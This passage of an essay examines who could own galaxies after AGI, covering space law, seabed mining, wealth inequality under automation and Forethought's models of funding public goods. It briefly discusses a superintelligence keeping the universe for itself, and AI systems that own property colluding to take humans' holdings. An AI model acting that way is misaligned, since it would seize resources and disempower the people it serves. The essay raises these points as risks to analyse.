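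The Treaty of Tordesillas did nothing for the tens of millions of people already living in the Americas, whom nobody had consulted. Later agreements between Spain and Portugal moved people from one crown to the other. In 1529 Spain sold Portugal its claim to the Moluccas, inhabited islands in what is now Indonesia, for 350,000 ducats. In 1750 the two crowns replaced the old line in South America, and Spain handed over the land of seven missions east of the Uruguay River. About 30,000 Guaraní were supposed to leave their homes. Many fought instead, and Spanish and Portuguese troops together defeated them.

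Distant galaxies appear to be empty, so the first settlers would probably have nobody to conquer. The similarity begins with the generations born after them. A child born in a galaxy that belongs to somebody else would live by rules the owner had chosen, on land the owner could sell. The owner would be governing people, even if the galaxy were called a holding. Children on Earth don't choose their country either, but in a democracy they can vote as adults, whereas an owner need not give anyone a vote. The ban on slavery would prevent the worst relationship between an owner and the inhabitants, but it would not determine who may tax them, try them for crimes, or change the rules when most of them disagree.

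Forethought sees some protection in having two powers rather than one. A single autocrat could impose his values on everybody and leave them nowhere else to go, while two systems would allow people to compare them, and perhaps to trade or compete. The protection depends on whether people can move. A defender of *AI 2040* raised the possibility of a right to leave, which would greatly help someone living near a border. But the nearest large galaxy to the Milky Way is about 2.5 million light-years away, so the right would be nearly worthless to someone in a galaxy ruled entirely by one owner.

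### Live and let live

The same defender of the scenario argued that critics underestimate how bad the alternative is. If people do not agree to leave one another alone, each group will fight to spread its own values over the whole future, and everyone else must hope that the winner's values turn out to be better than ordinary tolerance. People used to fight wars over religion, with each side thinking it would be terrible to let the other win. Agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other arrangements people have tried.

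European history partly supports the defender. In the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, the princes of the Holy Roman Empire settled a religious war by letting each ruler choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his own territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. The settlement left out Calvinists, but it held for about sixty years, until the Thirty Years' War began. The treaties that ended that war in 1648 also gave some religious minorities the right to worship in territories whose rulers did not share their faith. Dividing authority among rulers had brought a good deal of peace, but protecting people from their own rulers took additional rules.

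The objector who started this exchange worried that owners with fanatical beliefs, religious or secular, might fill their part of the universe with people raised to share those beliefs. A ban on torture and slavery would not prevent that. The defender replied that dogmas rarely survive unchanged for even a few hundred years, so over a very long time most such societies would probably become something richer and stranger.

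Another participant pointed out that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. A believer could tell an AI assistant to keep him faithful, and the assistant might be good at it. Others would do the same to prove their loyalty, so the practice could spread without a grand plan. The defender accepted that this would happen to some extent but expected it to affect only a small share of the universe, and suggested a general rule against people binding themselves forever without understanding what they are giving up. The history of religion is weak evidence for either participant's view, since no past religion had a tireless assistant to keep its members from changing their minds. The suggested rule would also have to apply inside every holding, including those whose owners most wanted to break it.

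## Space law and the dispute over whether anyone could own a galaxy

The plans to divide space among citizens or great powers would hand out something that nobody can own, on the usual reading of international law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 applies to all of outer space, so the Andromeda galaxy has the same legal status as the Moon. More than 110 countries have joined it, including the United States, China and Russia. Article I leaves every state free to explore and use space, but Article II bars states from gaining any part of it by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The tradable claims in *AI 2040* would therefore need either a new treaty or governments willing to leave the old one, which any of them can do on a year's notice.

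Article II mentions only national appropriation, which has encouraged private claimants. Gregory Nemitz, an American, announced in 2000 that he owned the asteroid Eros. When a NASA probe landed there the following year, he sent the agency a $20 bill for a century's parking. NASA refused to pay, he sued, and in 2004 a federal court dismissed the case because he had no property right that it could recognise. Most space lawyers think the treaty also rules out private ownership. Each government is responsible for what its citizens do in space, and a citizen's title has little effect unless a court will uphold it. A government that upheld a citizen's title to a galaxy would be keeping other countries out, much as if it had claimed the galaxy itself.

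Martinez and Johnson, in *Is space a Global Common?* (2026), point out that the Outer Space Treaty's phrase "province of all mankind" refers to the exploration and use of space, not to space itself. They read Article II as making ownership legally impossible for everyone, including humanity as a group. Each state is merely free to go there, as any ship may cross the open ocean. Proposals to give every person an equal share can sound as if humanity already owns space jointly, but in law no such property exists yet, and somebody would have to create it before anybody could divide it.

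### What a miner may keep

The crew of a trawler own the fish they catch on the high seas, though nobody owns the water. Many lawyers think the same applies in space, so a company could own the ice it digs out of the Moon without owning the crater. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, argues that the ban on appropriation in space exists to prevent conflicts over territory and does not extend to the use of minerals and other non-living resources.

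The United States wrote this view into law in 2015 with the Space Resource Exploration and Utilization Act, which allows American citizens to own, transport and sell what they extract but disclaims any American sovereignty over the asteroid or planet it came from. *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* argues that the act matters less for its content than as a sign of change in how space law is made and who makes it. Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a law that also grants property rights in resources collected in space, as EJIL Blog's *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law?* describes. States and experts still disagree about whether space mining is legal at all, according to *Space Mining in Practice*, an essay from the European Society of International Law. The disagreement is understandable, because a company that digs out and sells a whole deposit leaves very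 little of that place for anyone else to use.

The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon that the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020, support the miners' position. The signatories affirm that extracting resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation. They may also announce safety zones around their operations, so that others coordinate with them before coming close. A safety zone does not confer ownership, but only a few places near the Moon's poles have almost constant sunlight, and a long-lasting zone around one of them could keep rivals out about as well as ownership would. The Accords are not binding, do not amend the 1967 treaty and create no enforcement body, as Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) explains. *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) reports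 that Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026. China and Russia have not signed.

The United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which developed the 1967 treaty, works by consensus and is trying to agree on rules for using space resources. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), an interim text published in July 2025 by the chair and vice-chair of the committee's working group, puts the disputed wording in square brackets. All sides accepted that mining must not amount to national appropriation, but they disagreed on whether to add that extraction is not inherently appropriation. That October, the advocacy group Space Renaissance International, in its *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), listed this addition among the proposals that still lacked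 a common understanding.

Other wording in the draft would matter more to anyone hoping to own a galaxy. The draft defined space resources as things like minerals, water, ice and gases, and a bracketed phrase would have excluded solar energy, though starlight is a large part of what a galaxy could offer an owner. Miners would also have to restore a site to its original condition as far as practicable, which someone who took a planet apart for building material could hardly do.

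The chair, Steven Freeland, produced a consolidated draft in September 2026 by selecting, combining or removing the earlier alternatives, according to Ünüvar (2026) in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, though governments can still change the text. Freeland had told delegates in April that the group was aiming for consensus by 2027, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Even if the group reaches consensus, the principles would not be legally binding. In the same transcript, one delegation says that space needs no further legally binding agreements.

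If the American view wins, people will be able to own much of what is in space, but only after somebody has extracted it. Aschenbrenner could not buy a galaxy under this rule, but he could buy shares in a company that might get there before others. The rule rewards whoever arrives first with the best machines, which is close to the "seizers keepers" that MacAskill warned about. The distinction between a place and its contents also fails when a company mines an entire small asteroid, because no place remains for the law to protect.

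### Common heritage on the Moon and under the sea

Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind", and forbids any state, organisation or private person to own the surface or the resources still in the ground. The parties promised to set up an international regime to govern mining once mining was about to become feasible, but they have never done so. Only 17 states are parties since Saudi Arabia withdrew, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The agreement applies only within the solar system, so it would not cover other galaxies even if every country joined.

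Martinez and Johnson dislike the phrase because they think it turns a rule that nobody owns the Moon into a claim that humanity does, which they regard as a colonial attitude on an enormous scale. That reading is debatable, since the article prevents anybody from holding title and treats people more like the beneficiaries of a trust. Their evidence that governments have lost interest in the idea is stronger. In April 2020 an American executive order stated that the United States does not view space as a global commons. Research they cite found that the richer a country is per person, the less its space agreements use the language of commons. This is unsurprising, since a country that can already mine has more to gain from the freedom to do so than from a share of other countries' proceeds.

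The deep seabed is the one place where common heritage has a working authority. About half of the world's ocean floor lies beyond any country's jurisdiction. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea vests the minerals there in mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica, which opened in 1994, acts on mankind's behalf. A company needs a contract with the Authority and a member state's sponsorship. To explore for metal-rich nodules, it normally has to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for a future mining enterprise of its own. Because the Authority chooses, the company has a good reason to divide the area fairly.

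The Authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts, but by the start of 2026 it had not adopted rules for commercial mining. Its members have argued over the rules for more than a decade, and dozens of governments want a pause because nobody knows how much damage mining would do. The United States never joined the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within a week. In January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, changed its rules so that a company can apply to explore and to mine at the same time. The 1980 law disclaims sovereignty over the seabed, just as the 2015 law does over asteroids. The Seabed Authority objects that nobody may mine the area without its consent, but it has no ships to stop an American company.

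The seabed precedent is both encouraging and cautionary. Governments with very different interests created an institution that allocates sites and reserves some for latecomers, and it has operated for three decades. But they had to weaken its original terms to satisfy industrial countries, and the largest of those countries still did not join. The economist Elinor Ostrom found that users of fisheries and pastures have sometimes governed shared resources more successfully, but those users usually lived near one another.

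### Whether today's wealth could become galaxies

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, set off a separate argument around the start of 2026 about what happens to private fortunes after AGI. Trammell and Patel return to Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps rising because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital, meaning everything productive apart from labour, has needed workers to be useful. A bakery with ten ovens and two bakers gains little from an eleventh oven and a lot from a third baker. So as owners accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose, and capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between about 20% and 40%.

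If robots can do everything the bakers did, a robot can run the eleventh oven, which is then as useful as the first. Wages no longer shift income back towards workers, and nearly all of it goes to the owners of capital. How unequal incomes would be depends on who owns what when the change comes. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest figure on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation might raise the figure for income to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

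According to an earlier essay discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's wealth would grow at the same pace and existing shares would freeze. Trammell and Patel expect the shares to keep diverging, because some people will save more than others and some of the best investments are open only to the very rich. In the United States, private firms held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. If one family's wealth grows by 10% a year and another's by 9%, the first will be about two and a half times as rich after a century and almost a hundred times as rich after five centuries. Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital or the income from it.

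The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but that the premises are very unlikely to hold. They had stated that AI would replace all labour, that returns would stay high, and that a more stable world might let fortunes pass down intact. Mowshowitz added that humans must also survive, remain the main holders of capital, and invest sensibly in a world of minds far better than theirs. Governments must never redistribute wealth on a large scale, and everyone must respect private claims of any size. The proposed tax also requires a government that can collect it. Mowshowitz thought a planetary government could do that if those in power wanted it to, but he could not see what it would mean to tax a galaxy.

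The tax creates another problem for the original argument. A worldwide authority strong enough to tax every fortune could also limit the size of fortunes and decide whether they may include stars. The owners' wealth would then depend on a political decision from the start.

Mowshowitz does not object to inequality as such, and would happily accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times more wealth while other people owned galaxies. A commenter thought this overlooked how long people might live. If twenty owners held 99% of the universe's resources and shared nothing, everyone else would run out of usable energy in perhaps 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. The figures are illustrative, but the objection is sound, because galaxies that seem worthless to a person with ordinary needs could be very valuable to someone who hoped to live as long as physics allows.

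### Why the powerful might keep property law

The essay on owning galaxies, which compared human owners to the Aztecs, goes further than Mowshowitz's list and predicts that no property titles will survive. The same writer later asked readers to imagine being the superintelligence and choosing between keeping the universe to do whatever they preferred and handing everything to a species that barely managed to build them and might replace them later. The thought experiment assumes that the system wants things for itself, which alignment researchers are trying to prevent. If they fail, it is a good argument against relying on property titles.

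Property law might last for a different reason, which is that powerful actors find it useful. If thousands of AI systems with different aims owned things and traded with one another, none could be sure of remaining the strongest, so each would benefit from a general rule against taking what belongs to others. This is part of why Guive favours giving AI systems property, since a system with something to lose has a stake in the law. Governments have similar motives, because firms will not spend billions on a mine that a rival can seize. One country's proposed text for the UN principles lists predictability for investors as a purpose.

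The defender of *AI 2040*, who expects rich elites to prop up the existing order, added that the head of an AI company, acting alone, could not easily use its systems for private ends, because engineers, officials and large shareholders would all have to cooperate. Another commenter replied that new technology has often replaced one elite with another, as when industrialists overtook the landed aristocracy.

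Mowshowitz also doubted that giving AI systems a stake in the law would make them protect humans. If they are allowed to own property, they will probably end up with most of it, since they will invest better. They could then agree to respect one another's holdings and take everybody else's. Edward I did something similar in 1290, when he expelled the Jews from England and took their houses and the debts owed to them, while his Christian subjects' titles to land remained as secure as before. Powerful actors have reasons to want some system of property. Those reasons extend to people without power only if excluding them would hurt the powerful, and after AGI it might hurt them very little.

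### Who would make the titles

In one old view, ownership needs no collective decision, and a person who reaches an empty place and puts it to use owns it. In the California gold rush, though, first possession depended on rules that groups of miners had agreed on. From 1848 tens of thousands of prospectors dug on land that the United States had just acquired from Mexico, with no federal mining law to guide them. The miners in each district held meetings and voted on how large a claim could be, how often its holder had to work it and who would settle quarrels. Congress recognised these customs in 1866. The miners also decided who could hold a claim. Many districts barred Chinese miners, and nobody consulted the native people whose land it had been.

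Settlers in space would need the same kind of agreement. A probe that reached one star in Andromeda might gain that star, everything within ten light-years or the whole galaxy of perhaps a trillion stars, depending on a rule that people have yet to choose. Without a rule, a settler with strong enough defences could still hold whatever she could guard. But she would have possession without legal title, and could sell only to buyers who could guard it too.

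Dividing the future among owners would take a collective decision, though it need not be democratic or repeated every year. A single conference could hand out the galaxies and then dissolve. Its delegates would first have to settle who counts as a person, whether shares can be sold and who will act against a thief, and each answer would apply to everybody.

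## Forethought's model of public goods among billions of owners

Suppose such a conference succeeds, so that everybody owns a galaxy, nobody can seize anyone else's, and the owners live in peace. Forethought uses a small example to show how much they could still lose. A million people own a galaxy each. Each owner can fill her galaxy with simulated copies of herself, or with something all the owners think good, such as civilisations of happy people. She cares a thousand times as much about her own copies as about the same amount of the shared good, and she doesn't care about other people's copies.

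Suppose an owner values a galaxy full of copies of herself at 1 and a galaxy full of the shared good at 0.001. If all the owners make copies, each gets 1, but if they all make the shared good, each gets 1,000, because there are a million galaxies of it and each owner values it wherever it is.

Owners who decide independently will not switch to the shared good. Suppose the other 999,999 owners have already switched. Their galaxies are worth 999.999 to the remaining owner whatever she does. Her own galaxy adds 0.001 if she joins them and 1 if she fills it with copies, so she prefers the copies. If the others have not switched, copies are still worth 0.999 more to her. Every owner faces the same payoffs, so they all make copies and get 1 each. They need not be especially selfish, since an owner who valued her copies only twice as much as the shared good would do the same.

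Swaps between pairs of owners help much less than deals to produce a shared good. When two owners with different ideals each adapt their galaxy to suit the other, each can get at most the equivalent of two ideal galaxies instead of one. A hundredfold gain would require a design that a hundred different moral outlooks all considered nearly perfect, and there probably isn't one. With a shared good, everyone makes the same thing, so a deal can include any number of people.

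### From street lamps to charity

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory of public goods in 1954. He concluded that market prices could not supply the right amount of them, because each person gains by pretending to want them less than he does. His argument covers things that people use, like street lamps. Milton Friedman, a well-known defender of markets, applied similar reasoning to charity in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the earliest version of the charity argument that Forethought knows of. Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that its relief benefited him equally whoever paid. So people might all be willing to give if everyone else did, but unwilling without that assurance. He thought public pressure could be enough to get people to give in a small community, but much less so in a large, impersonal society.

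Paul Christiano later called such goods "moral public goods" and gave the example of a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares roughly as much about herself as about all the peasants combined. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does her, but she cares a million times less about any one peasant than about herself, so giving a dollar away is worth only a hundredth as much to her as keeping it. Under a tax on all nobles, each dollar she pays comes with $999 from the others, and the $1,000 the peasants get is worth ten times as much to her as her own dollar. She therefore gives nothing to charity but supports the tax.

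Christiano was arguing against the libertarian David Friedman, who had written that if most people want to feed a hungry man, a kind person will do it without help from politicians.

### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought's main example has ten billion people and $100 trillion. Each person judges the result by the formula

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what she spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what she spends on copies of herself, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. Because of the square root, the first hundred dollars of basics matter much more to her than the next hundred. Each dollar spent on copies adds 0.025, however many she already has, while each dollar spent on the shared good adds only five trillionths, which is five billion times less.

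Once an owner has spent x dollars on basics, another dollar of basics is worth 1/(2√x) to her. This falls to 0.025 at $400, and after that she does better to buy copies. A single ruler who owned everything would therefore spend $400 on basics and the rest of the $100 trillion on copies. He could pay for an enormous amount of the shared good, but each dollar spent on it would bring him far less than a dollar spent on copies.

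Dividing the money equally gives each person $10,000. Each person who decides alone follows the ruler's reasoning and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies.

Suppose all ten billion owners agree that each will give a dollar if the rest do. Giving up one dollar then puts ten billion dollars into the shared good, which is worth 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each owner. That is twice as much as a dollar of copies, so nobody buys copies any more. Basics are worth buying only while another dollar of them is worth at least 0.05, so each owner spends $100 on basics and gives the other $9,900.

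| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The formula gives each owner a score of 260 when they all decide separately and 505 when they act together. The agreement is hard to keep because a single owner who kept all her money while the others contributed would score about 755.

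The shared good gets money only if at least five billion people take part, because each person values a dollar spent on copies five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. If four billion people each gave a dollar, the total would be worth 0.02 to each of them, less than the 0.025 each would get by spending their own dollar on copies. If six billion people did, it would be worth 0.03. Six billion of the ten billion people could therefore make a worthwhile deal by themselves while the other four billion paid nothing, so each person has a reason to hope to be among the four billion.

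Forethought does not know how much more people will care about their private projects than about public goods, but it finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. If the ratio were a few thousand, a world run by a few hundred people would fund no public goods of this kind, while one with a hundred thousand equal owners could fund many. This is Forethought's argument for spreading power widely, and it does not depend on anyone caring about fairness.

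When all ten billion people in the example act together, what they agree to produce also matters more than how altruistic each of them is. Someone who values her copies four billion times as much as the shared good gives just as much as someone who values them a thousand times as much.

### Where the result weakens

All of this depends on the formula's shape, particularly its assumption that copies and the shared good never lose their appeal. Forethought thinks this plausible because people who become extremely rich will quickly satisfy their ordinary wants, leaving only wants that have no limit. It also expects people whose wants do have limits to trade away most of their distant resources to people whose wants do not, much as cautious Bob gave up part of his gamble to Annie. But those trades would leave the resources with fewer owners, so the process that makes the formula realistic could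 also push the number of owners below the minimum needed for them to fund anything together.

If private wants do run out gradually, the order of the three cases changes. Suppose a hundred people each give equal weight to their own projects and the shared good, and value each by the square root of the money spent on it. Under Forethought's equations, a ruler who owns everything spends 50% on the shared good. If the hundred people own equal shares instead, they spend about 1% on it when they decide alone and about 99% when they act together.

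The ruler provides the shared good fairly well because he has so much that he is no longer tempted to spend more on his own projects. Each small owner still has pressing private wants and can see that others are already contributing, so giving everybody a galaxy and leaving them alone is the worst of the three arrangements for goods of this kind. But the comparison favors the ruler because it assumes that he wants the same shared good as everybody else.

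Forethought uses cases like the following to show that a ruler can sometimes fund more of a shared good than owners who cooperate perfectly. Suppose a hundred people have 1,000 units between them, and each wants exactly one unit for herself before anything else. A unit of the shared good is worth 0.005 to each person, or 0.5 to all of them together, which is less than the 1 that a person gets from her own first unit. The group therefore keeps 100 units and gives 900, while a ruler with all 1,000 would keep one and give 999. Forethought admits that it may well have overlooked some common kind of preference.

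People may also give a fixed fraction of their money whatever it achieves. Someone who always gives 10% gives $1,000 out of $10,000 whether or not ten billion others match her, so an agreement to match donations wouldn't change how much she gives. According to Forethought, this fits how people behave today, since donors rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had believed. Forethought adds that such a person cares about what she gives rather than about the total, so the good is hardly a public good for her.

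Foreign aid provides some evidence for the fixed fraction. If voters responded to matching, those in a large country should favour more aid, because more people's dollars match each taxpayer's dollar. Since 1970 the United Nations has asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Luxembourg have met the target for many years, while the United States has stayed far below it. These countries differ in much besides size, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it conflicts with what Forethought's main example would predict.

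A deal to fund a public good also requires people to want some of the same things. If their values converged completely, they would fund the good without a deal, and if they had nothing in common, they would have nothing to agree on. Most people today value health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought warns in *Convergence and Compromise* that these are useful for almost any aim, so people who agree on them may still have different aims.

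A deal among some people may attract more support than a deal among everyone. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a unit of benefit to her nation at 0.01 and a unit of the worldwide good at 0.0001. Each unit she gives is worth 10 million to her if she acts together with a billion compatriots, but only 1 million if she acts with all ten billion people. She will therefore fund the national good, so a better way of making agreements will strengthen nationalism in this case.

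Finally, owners may cooperate to produce something bad. Large groups might cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively. They might set aside vast regions as nature reserves, which Forethought thinks could be worth less than people's private enjoyments. Humans who cooperate only with one another might fill space with human-like minds even if other minds could flourish more with the same resources. A group that can act together is also a better target for threats, because someone can threaten to create something they all hate. Forethought expects cooperation to leave such a group better off on the whole, but it is less confident that this holds for people who care mainly about preventing terrible outcomes.

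### Promises to pay if others pay

Governments solve the free-rider problem by making everyone pay for public goods. Forethought was at first optimistic that owners could fund these goods without governments, by signing contracts in whatever groups they liked, because advanced AI would make partners easier to find and promises easier to trust. It now doubts that this would be enough.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok 1998) describes a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A man who comes to dig while everybody else stays home wastes his effort. The mayor can remove that worry by promising that work will start only if enough people turn up. This is an assurance contract, and crowdfunding websites use one when they refund donors to projects that miss their funding target. But a man who expects enough others to come still does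 better by staying home, which gets him 950 in Tabarrok's example, compared with 900 for digging. The mayor could remove this advantage by announcing that work will start only if everyone comes, but then the town would flood if even one person overslept.

Forethought modelled a contract that can succeed even if some people don't sign. A thousand people can sign, and if at least 900 do, each signer pays $1 towards the shared good. Everyone values each dollar spent on the good at one cent, so a successful contract gives each person at least $9 worth of benefit.

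Signing makes a difference only if exactly 899 others sign, in which case the signer pays $1 for a $9 benefit and gains $8. If 900 or more others have signed, she pays a dollar for nothing, and if fewer than 899 have, nothing happens either way. People are indifferent between signing and refusing when each signs with a probability of about 89.5%. The contract then succeeds only about a third of the time, though it would make everyone better off.

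Larger groups stand to gain more, but each signer is less likely to be decisive. If 100 million people value the shared good at 0.1% of their private spending, each would get $90,000 worth of benefit for $1, and the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, each would still get $900 worth for $1, but Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001%. Its own equation gives about 0.1%, though the contract almost always fails on either figure.

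These results assume that everybody behaves alike. The contract could also succeed if exactly 900 particular people signed, each knowing that it would fail without her. An AI organiser could draw up the list and tell each person this, but then any one of them could make the contract fail by not signing.

Tabarrok's own proposal adds a bonus, which an entrepreneur promises to pay everyone who signed if too few people sign. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), each person is asked for $80 towards something worth $100 to him. A signer collects the bonus if the contract fails, and pays $80 for a $100 benefit if it succeeds and needed his signature. When everyone's signature is necessary, signing is the best choice whatever a person expects the others to do.

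Forethought objects that the bonus pays out only if the contract fails, while people are tempted to stay out because they hope it will succeed without them. If the contract needs only 90% of people, they can still hope for that. The bonuses also have to be small, since anyone who could fund large ones could spend the money on the shared good instead.

Tabarrok considered an entrepreneur who doesn't know how much each person values the good. In one case, the values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the good costs nothing to make. The entrepreneur maximizes profit by requiring signatures from half the people, and the contract succeeds half the time. For a million people, who value the good at about $500,000 in total, Tabarrok's formula gives an average profit of only about $200. The blog post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* finds that profit in this case grows only with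 the square root of the population, although Tabarrok had thought it would grow in proportion. The post concludes that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, but suggests that AGI might do better by predicting what people value.

Tabarrok is more hopeful. *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), posted on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, reports that refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, and presents them as a challenge to Samuelson's pessimism. Refund bonuses may well fund bridges and parks, but laboratory groups are small, and Forethought is worried about groups so large that hardly anyone expects her own signature to decide the outcome.

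Quadratic funding instead matches small donations generously. The usual rule adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the total. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, while a single gift of $100 brings only $100. Donors have a much stronger reason to give, but somebody has to supply the other $9,900 of that $10,000. Forethought cannot see where that money would come from without a government that taxes.

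### Whether people will join at all

A general result helps explain these disappointments. Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, observe that economists had designed many schemes for funding public goods on the assumption that everyone must take part. But if nobody can be excluded from the good, people may prefer to stay out of the scheme and still enjoy the good.

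In Forethought's first example, two people use a scheme that charges each person according to how much they value the public good. The first has 10 units of money and cares equally about the good and her own spending. The second has 20 and puts 70% of the weight on his own spending. If both join, she pays 5, he pays 6, and the good reaches 11. If she stays out, he still pays 6, so she loses 5 units of the good but saves 5 units of money, which leaves her slightly better off. He would also gain by staying out if she joined, so each prefers that only the other join.

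The problem gets worse in larger groups. With ten people, the person who would pay least will stay out if her own spending has more than about 3% of the weight in her preferences. With a thousand people, the threshold is about 0.01%. Saijo and Yamato then proved more generally that, under mild conditions, no scheme can give everyone a reason to join in every economy. The main condition is that existing members do not pay more in total when somebody new joins. The theorem covers schemes in which people decide once. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, where people can see who paid before, and thinks one of these might work.

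Saijo and Yamato point out one exception, in which an organiser cancels the whole project unless everyone joins. He could do this only if he had enough power to stop people from producing the good without him, which would give him much in common with a state.

The theorem also concerns goods that people can supply in any quantity. When a good is all or nothing, as a dike is, Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) report that voluntary participation can lead to an efficient result. Happy civilisations in distant galaxies come in any quantity, so Saijo and Yamato's case is more relevant here. All-or-nothing provision doesn't guarantee success either. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) let people choose whether to join before bargaining starts, and found that even very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient outcome and that a kind of coercion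 restores it. Cheap AI negotiators would lower the costs of bargaining, but they wouldn't give anybody a better reason to take part.

People in experiments cooperate more than these theories predict. Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game and found that outcomes were inefficient, but less so than expected, particularly in larger groups. Saijo and Yamato mention experiments in which cooperation grew out of spite, because some players were willing to lose money to stop others from free riding. Resentment may thus help get people to contribute, as taxes do. It is unclear whether owners would resent strangers in other galaxies, or would let the AI systems managing their property act on that resentment.

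AI could also give owners a new way to avoid paying for shared goods. Suppose an organiser knew everyone's values precisely enough to offer each owner a deal they were certain to accept. A contract that needs every signature would then no longer be fragile. But an owner who expected the offer could change her own values beforehand so that she no longer cared about the shared good. The organiser would leave her out because she would refuse, and the others would pay for the good she used to want. If every owner did this, nobody would sign and the good would go unfunded.

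The organiser might respond by promising to include anyone who had ever cared about the good, if it could verify their past values. An owner who altered her values after the promise would only wreck the deal, so she would have no reason to. But she might alter them before the promise. Each side would then rush to commit first, and Forethought suspects that this problem may have no solution.

### Cooperating with strangers out of reach

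Forethought also describes a way to fund shared goods without contracts or taxes, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It relies on a person's choice being evidence about what similar people will choose. A voter may reason that if she stays at home, thousands of people who think like her are probably staying at home too. The universe may contain huge numbers of agents who reason as she does, most of them too far away ever to affect her. If she spends a dollar on the shared good, she learns that many of them probably do the same, and she values what they produce, whereas she would not value copies they made of themselves. Even a 1% correlation between her choices and theirs could matter a great deal, and Forethought suggests that each dollar might correspond to more than 10³⁰ dollars of the shared good. She cannot expect to free-ride, because the others would free-ride too. The argument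 applies equally to a dictator. But it persuades only people who accept this kind of evidence as a reason to act. On the rival view, which counts only what a choice causes, her dollar buys a dollar's worth of the good. Forethought's researchers disagree about how large the effect would be, and the civilisations able to reason this way might agree only on things like survival and growth.

### Voting for a tax

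Forethought concludes that the best approach it knows is to spread power widely and keep one government, or a few, that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. Voting removes the free-rider problem because the tax applies to everybody. In the main example, keeping a dollar is worth 0.025 to a donor and giving it away is worth five trillionths, so she keeps it. Paying the same dollar through a tax on everybody is worth 0.05 to her, so she votes for the tax. She still needs leaders who will spend the money as she intended.

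Dividing space between great powers could recreate the free-rider problem between governments, even if each government solved it at home. If the ten billion lived in two equal countries that did not cooperate, each dollar a taxpayer contributed would bring in five billion, and she would value that exactly as much as a dollar spent on copies. With three such countries, none would fund the shared good.

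Forethought acknowledges that governments tax people for things they do not value, and that even a democracy may not fund public goods that only a minority wants. It would prefer a method that let any group fund what its members care about without charging anyone else, but it has not found one.

Forethought presents the tax as an addition to private ownership, but in its main example the tax takes $9,900 of every $10,000. Each person would still own a galaxy in name but would have sole control of only 1% of it. If people's values are closer to those of today's donors, who give a fixed fraction, the best tax would be far lower and people would control much more of what they own. Nobody yet knows which values people will have if they live for thousands of years and own more than they could ever use.

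## Krier's proposal to let AI agents bargain in place of regulation

Forethought falls back on taxes because it doubts that billions of owners would pay for shared goods by contract. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, is more hopeful about private deals in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). His essay is about fumes, noise and building permits after AGI, not the division of galaxies. But if AI agents can settle conflicts between neighbours without a regulator, a future divided among owners would need much less government than its critics think.

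### The rancher and the farmer

The idea goes back to Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which gives the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. The first steer destroys $1 worth of crops a year, the second another $2 and the third another $3. Suppose the first two steers earn the rancher more than the damage they do, but the third earns him only $2.

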